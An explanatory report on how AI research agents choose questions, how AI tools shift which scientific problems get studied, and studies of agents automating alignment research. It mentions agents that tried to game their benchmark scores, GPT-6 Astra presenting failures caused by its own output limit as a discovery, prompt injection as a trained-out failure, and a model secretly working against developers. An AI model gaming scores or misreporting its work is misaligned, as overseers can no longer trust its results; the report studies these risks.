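Earlier test runs suggest that a model's choice of question depends heavily on a sentence or two in its instructions. When the instructions set the field as computer science, GPT-6.1 Sol chose topics such as document retrieval and the temporary storage of data. After Fujimura replaced the field with a sentence about societal problems, 14 of the model's 15 candidates were about such problems. When the instructions described the readers as future AI research agents, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote mostly about language models and research practice.

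In one run, 7 of the 15 candidates concerned compression, storage or similar limits, apparently because the instructions had placed such limits on the agent itself. Fujimura also changed other parts of the instructions between runs, so these comparisons are not controlled. They still suggest that whoever writes the instructions makes much of the choice of research questions, possibly without meaning to.

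In the five main runs, the agents were much better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research. Claude Opus 5.5 re-ran the analysis behind every first draft and got the same numbers, although it found problems with how the drafts interpreted them. Two other AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, rated the final papers at or near the level of a conference workshop and gave them low marks for novelty. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they judged that the study's design made its main answer partly predictable. Fujimura thinks the agents were weakest at choosing a question that matters and whose answer the design doesn't fix in advance.

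These agents may have done more reliable work than those in *Into the Unknown* partly because they could discard any question that looked too difficult. An agent that chooses its own problems can look competent by choosing easy ones. No human expert has graded the five papers, so the comparison is rough.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work and had human graders assess them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that the group applies to its staff. The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that involve judgement. They could suggest promising research directions, but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested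 models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. Besides the mistake in execution, this was a mistake in judgement that could have led a researcher to spend weeks trying to explain a result caused by the limit.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which Epoch AI published in November, found that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models all fell short of the staff standard. The six included the two models that rank highest on Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities.

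In Kanke's study, the model's less obvious ideas tended to come later, and its own ranking was not much help in finding them. Until models get better at choosing research questions, it makes sense to ask them for a long list and read all of it.

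## How do AI assistants change which problems get studied?

An AI model with poor research taste can still change what scientists study, because people tend to do more of whatever a new tool makes easier. If the tool works best on problems with plenty of data, researchers may neglect the rest. But the tool could also make a neglected problem practical to study for the first time. Studies of the natural sciences have found signs of both effects.

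### AI papers cover slightly less ground

The main evidence for narrowing comes from a 2026 *Nature* article by Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six fields, including biology, physics and medicine, and trained a language model to identify from titles and abstracts which papers used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations.

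To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew batches of papers and measured how far each batch spread:

knowledge extent = distance from the centre of the batch to the furthest paper

The median extent of AI papers was 4.63% smaller than that of other papers. Their extent was smaller in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI papers were also more tightly clustered, so the result doesn't depend only on a few outliers.

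The 4.63% figure is a difference between AI papers and other papers, not a measure of how much science as a whole narrowed. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they can't have narrowed science much directly.

The amount of available data seems to explain much of the difference. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was almost unrelated to a topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding priority, but was more common where data was abundant. They worry that scientists will neglect questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for which data is bound to be scarce.

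It is hard to tell whether AI caused any of this, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Scientists who adopt AI may already be more productive. Their advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but ambition and good connections don't always show up in an early publication record. An even simpler explanation for the narrower range of topics is that people who already work on data-rich topics have more use for AI. AI papers would then cover less ground even if nobody had changed topic.

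Most of the AI in these papers was also older machine learning, such as image classifiers. A scientist who asks a chatbot for ideas and doesn't mention it in the abstract would count as not using AI. The study is therefore weak evidence about what today's assistants do.

### AlphaFold and the neglected proteins

Hill and Stein (2026) were better placed to separate cause from effect in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, which studied AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Determining one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes almost all at once.

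About 8% of the proteins in the study's main database already had a shape from experiments, so for them the predictions added little. If AlphaFold affected research, work on the other 92% should have grown faster after its release. Hill and Stein compared the growth rates of the two groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that papers on the solved proteins fall from 1,000 to 900 a year while papers on the unsolved ones rise from 100 to 110. The relative increase for the unsolved proteins is:

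(110 / 100) / (900 / 1,000) − 1 ≈ 22%

Across 546,646 proteins, Hill and Stein estimated a relative increase of 16% to 25%, depending on how they counted papers that each covered several proteins. By 2024 the increase had reached 35% to 40%. As the example shows, some of it could come from researchers leaving the solved proteins, so total research may not have grown.

There are good reasons to think AlphaFold caused the relative increase in research on unsolved proteins. Research on solved and unsolved proteins had grown at similar rates before its release, and by 2024 papers on unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold than papers on solved ones. But only about 2% of all protein papers cited it that year. If the relative increase came entirely from new work on unsolved proteins, more than a quarter of the 2024 papers on them would be part of that increase. Either most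 people who use AlphaFold don't cite it, which Hill and Stein consider possible, or something else contributed.

The change was also modest compared with the earlier neglect. Before AlphaFold, solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers each as unsolved ones. A relative increase of 35% to 40% in papers on unsolved proteins reduces that ratio to roughly 6 to 13 times.

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found a similar change in different records. The share of new experimental structures that came from unfamiliar kinds of protein had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline stopped after AlphaFold's release, mainly in papers that cited AlphaFold and for proteins whose shapes it predicted with confidence. Sun and colleagues also estimated that, in papers that use structural information, work on understudied human genes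 rose by 29% in relative terms. Stoeger and colleagues had found that scientists were ignoring genes of this kind.

To explain why some tools narrow research and others broaden it, Sun and colleagues suggest asking where a tool improves the odds most:

information gain = chance of success with the tool / chance of success without it

If the gain is largest for familiar problems, they call the tool data-reinforcing. If it is largest for unfamiliar ones, they call it frontier-expanding. Suppose a familiar project is worth 1 if it succeeds and a novel one is worth 4. The expected values, with invented chances of success, are:

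| | No tool | Data-reinforcing tool | Frontier-expanding tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar project | 50% × 1 = 0.50 | 80% × 1 = 0.80 | 55% × 1 = 0.55 |
| Novel project | 5% × 4 = 0.20 | 6% × 4 = 0.24 | 15% × 4 = 0.60 |

Both tools make the novel project more likely to succeed, but only the frontier-expanding tool makes it the better choice. With the data-reinforcing tool, a researcher who chooses the novel project gives up more than before.

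An older technique for working out protein shapes is a data-reinforcing tool because it needs a similar known shape as a starting point. Hill and Stein found that researchers began using AlphaFold's predictions as starting points instead, which made the technique useful for less familiar proteins. Among the structures they examined for proteins with no known relative, the share that used the technique rose from just under 50% to about 70%.

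The AlphaFold results don't contradict those of Hao and colleagues. AlphaFold is one unusually good tool in one field, while their *Nature* study averages over decades of different methods. The study would also count a biologist as not using AI if they looked up a predicted protein shape but didn't mention it in the title or abstract. If AlphaFold leads such biologists to study new proteins, it widens the range of the papers counted as non-AI, which makes AI seem to narrow research more than it does.

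Even a tool that opens up new problems may affect only part of a field. Hill and Stein found no sign that, up to 2024, early drug research had moved towards proteins whose structures AlphaFold had newly predicted, although that estimate is imprecise. One likely reason is that drug developers also need to know what a protein does and whether it matters in a disease, which AlphaFold doesn't predict.

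### More ideas than anyone can test

AI can also change problem choice by producing ideas faster than people can test them. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. They also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. These results are self-reported, and Google, which sells AI tools, ran the survey with researchers at MIT, although it has little reason to exaggerate the backlog.

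Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that the scientists use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Suppose a laboratory used to have 10 promising ideas a year and test 5 of them. With AI, it has 30 and tests 6, so it now has to turn down 24 ideas a year instead of 5. Choosing well becomes more important, and current models don't help much with that. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

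Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), it found that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, and not on the problems they say are hardest. This is sensible for each scientist, but if AI saves time mainly on the easier problems, those problems become even more attractive.

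People still seem to write most of the specific research questions. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked the model what to investigate when exploring a new direction, but when developing a particular question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. AI can therefore influence a scientist's choice by suggesting the options. If thousands of scientists ask the same few models, they may all choose from similar lists, just as four of Fujimura's five independent agents chose the same new kind of data.

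### Nine agents and one score

AI agents have carried out whole alignment research projects, but on problems that people chose. Wen and colleagues at Anthropic gave agents the problem of training a strong model with a weak model's labels, and measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR). A PGR of 1 means the strong model performs as well as it would if trained on correct labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

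The comparison exaggerates the agents' advantage. The researchers were adjusting existing methods rather than inventing new ones, and they had far less working time. The agents could also check their score without limit, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test. Still, 0.97 is a very large improvement, and the agents succeeded with several approaches that the researchers had expected to fail.

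Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different, loosely described direction in one run and let the agents choose their own in another. The agents that chose for themselves soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the strong model learn from its own predictions. The agents with assigned directions improved faster and finished with a higher score, but there was only one team of each kind, so chance may explain part of the difference. Detailed instructions worked less well than vague ones. When Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance, the ideas clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded principled did not work.

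Wen and colleagues then checked whether the discoveries were useful elsewhere. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but not on coding. They tried a third, which had reached a PGR of 0.78, in Anthropic's training system for Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger, released model. It improved the result by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspect that they drew out the larger model's preferences badly, and they tried only one way of doing so. A PGR near 1 on small models may therefore be of little use to a developer in predicting how a method will perform on a large one, although one disappointing attempt doesn't show that the method can't work.

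Wen and colleagues chose this problem because it is outcome-gradable, so agents can try hundreds of ideas and learn from every failure without anyone judging the results. But agents can't tell from the score when it has stopped measuring what people care about. Scoring also requires the correct answers, so the approach is limited to problems where somebody already knows them.

### Ten failures that researchers can already measure

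The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used problems closer to those in products. It covered ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy, deception and revealing private information. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 invented ways to train each failure out of small models.

Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public benchmarks, partly so that success would not depend on anyone's opinion of the research. They deliberately left out problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, where nobody can score a solution. To make the score harder to satisfy by accident, they used three to five benchmarks for most failures and combined them with a geometric mean. Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and 10% on a third:

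(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.40

An ordinary average would be 0.57. If the method made no progress on the third benchmark, its combined score would be 0. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

The best-scoring methods beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Most also did well in conversations where another AI model tried to provoke the bad behaviour. (Claude models ran and judged those conversations, so they may have shared some blind spots with the Claude agents that invented the methods.)

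The choice of benchmarks mattered a great deal. When a team of agents worked with a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others, it closed 2% of the gap and widened it by 12%. The agents had improved the score as instructed, but a person who saw only that score would have thought the problem was mostly solved. Some agents in both studies also tried to game the score, so a good measure has to withstand deliberate exploitation as well as honest mistakes.

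Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for training methods. The researchers, who had 2.5 years of experience on average, could spend up to eight hours on each idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. For each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took about six hours on average to get ahead.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't correct them. The geometric mean adds to this disadvantage, because neglecting one benchmark reduces the whole score to zero. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero.

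The agents' top score was also the best of roughly 150, which makes it look better than it is. If all the methods were equally good and each measurement had a typical error of 2 points, the highest of 150 scores would be about 5 points too high on average, while the highest of four, roughly the number of human ideas for each failure, would be about 2 points too high. The study is stronger evidence that agents with fast feedback can beat a researcher's first attempt than that agents have better ideas than researchers.

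Human ideas didn't help the agents either. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, with similar results. For one failure, they also gave five agents five different human ideas. These teams began with a wider range of methods, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts, and their final scores were no better.

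In the first study, by contrast, assigned directions helped. The obvious approach may already have been good in the second study, because the failures were well studied and all the agents read a shared survey of earlier research before they started. The second study also compared seven teams of each kind, while the first compared only one, but it did so on a single failure.

In both studies, a "direction" was a way of solving a problem that people had already chosen and could measure. The results suggest that agents may not need a researcher to pick the method, but provide no evidence about whether they need one to pick the problem.

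### Can volume make up for weak taste?

Wen and colleagues suggest that automated research may not need much taste. If only the final result matters, they write, it is "debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". An agent that can't tell which idea is best can try them all and keep the one that works best.

This argument is strong when the test is reliable. Suppose a researcher with good taste tests 5 ideas, each with a 20% chance of being good, while agents test 100 ideas with a 2% chance each. The researcher has a 67% chance of finding at least one good idea, and the agents have an 87% chance. Chen and colleagues put the cost at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a human researcher, so the agents may also be cheaper.

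The argument becomes much weaker if bad ideas sometimes pass. On average, the researcher tests one good idea and four bad ones, and the agents test two good ideas and 98 bad ones. If every good idea passes, the share of passing ideas that are really good is:

| Bad ideas that pass the test | Researcher | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 83% | 29% |
| 30% | 45% | 6% |

A second test can fix this if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With two such tests that each let through 5% of bad ideas, 89% of the agents' surviving ideas would be good. But if both tests have the same flaw, the second won't catch the bad ideas that the first let through.

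Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that much of alignment research lacks a reliable test. Some tasks, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, have no exact criteria but are still easy to check. Steering a body of research is much harder to check, and so is deciding what a proxy shows about a model's real behaviour.

AI agents will probably make research errors harder to catch, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. And if agents produce far more research, reviewers will have less time for each piece.

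A large volume of research can also look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a new model is secretly working against its developers. Ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety rise to 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1, and the chance that the model is working against its developers falls to about 0.1%.

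Now suppose all ten papers depend on the same assumption about how models work. After reading them, you still think there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, in which case the papers are worthless and you are back to 50%. The chance that the model is dangerous is then:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

That is about 50 times higher, although no paper reported its result wrongly. A hundred more papers based on the same assumption would hardly change it. Agents running the same model are especially likely to share assumptions, and in both Anthropic studies they tended to converge on a few methods. More attempts are most useful when they differ, so someone still needs to make sure that they do.

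Bowkis and colleagues present an argument rather than an experiment, and they don't estimate how often such errors would occur. The second Anthropic study is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading, since the gains on public benchmarks mostly carried over to tests that the agents had never seen. But the tests covered failures that researchers already knew how to recognise. There isn't even an imperfect score for choosing between problems, so agents could keep raising PGR without finding out whether weak-to-strong training was the right thing to study.

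Wen and colleagues have a second argument that doesn't depend on volume replacing taste. By taking over well-specified problems, agents could free researchers to work on vaguer and riskier ones, where judgement is needed most. That may happen, but researchers could also spend the saved time on more measurable problems. If agents make those problems take much less effort, they act like the data-reinforcing tool, and researchers who need visible output will have more reason to choose them. Neither Anthropic study tracked what researchers did with the time they saved.

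### Who decides what?

Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine them. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar early stage of automation, followed by a later one in which people act more like a funding body.

| Decision | Anthropic's second study | Early automation (Bowkis) | Later automation (Bowkis) |
|---|---|---|---|
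| Who states the problem? | People | People | Agents propose whole lines of research, and people steer broadly |
| Who picks the measure? | People | People | Agents |
| Who decides when to stop? | A rule set by people: 48 hours, or no further improvement | People judge whether the evidence is sufficient | People allocate resources, but agents increasingly assemble the evidence |

The riskiest change is probably letting agents choose the measure. A good measure can reveal a flaw in an agent's method, but a flaw in the measure may carry over to every method that agents develop with it. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations, so evaluation design may also be where people's time is most valuable.

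It is hard for people to keep control of what gets measured, because routine work involves small choices about it. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret an ambiguous response. Bowkis and colleagues point out that these details affect what the experiment can show. The person who wrote the original question may therefore not have decided what the agent measured.

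People also still have to notice new problems. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can't work on a failure that is too new or rare to have a benchmark. When OpenAI's testers felt that something was slightly off about GPT-4o, the release process had no sycophancy score for an agent to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. This would make the step from finding a problem to formulating it much faster, but somebody would still have to recognise the first examples as a failure.

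The decision to stop gets less attention, but agents can stop too early or too late. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up with more than half of their model budget unspent. In Anthropic's second study, the agents stopped after 48 hours, or earlier if their score had levelled off. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues took methods from different points on the agents' leaderboard and tested them in the separate conversations. Methods from the middle of the leaderboard gave almost as much benefit as those at the top. A person watching only the score would have seen steady progress and let the agents continue. To know when to stop them, that person would have needed a second measure that the agents were not trying to improve.
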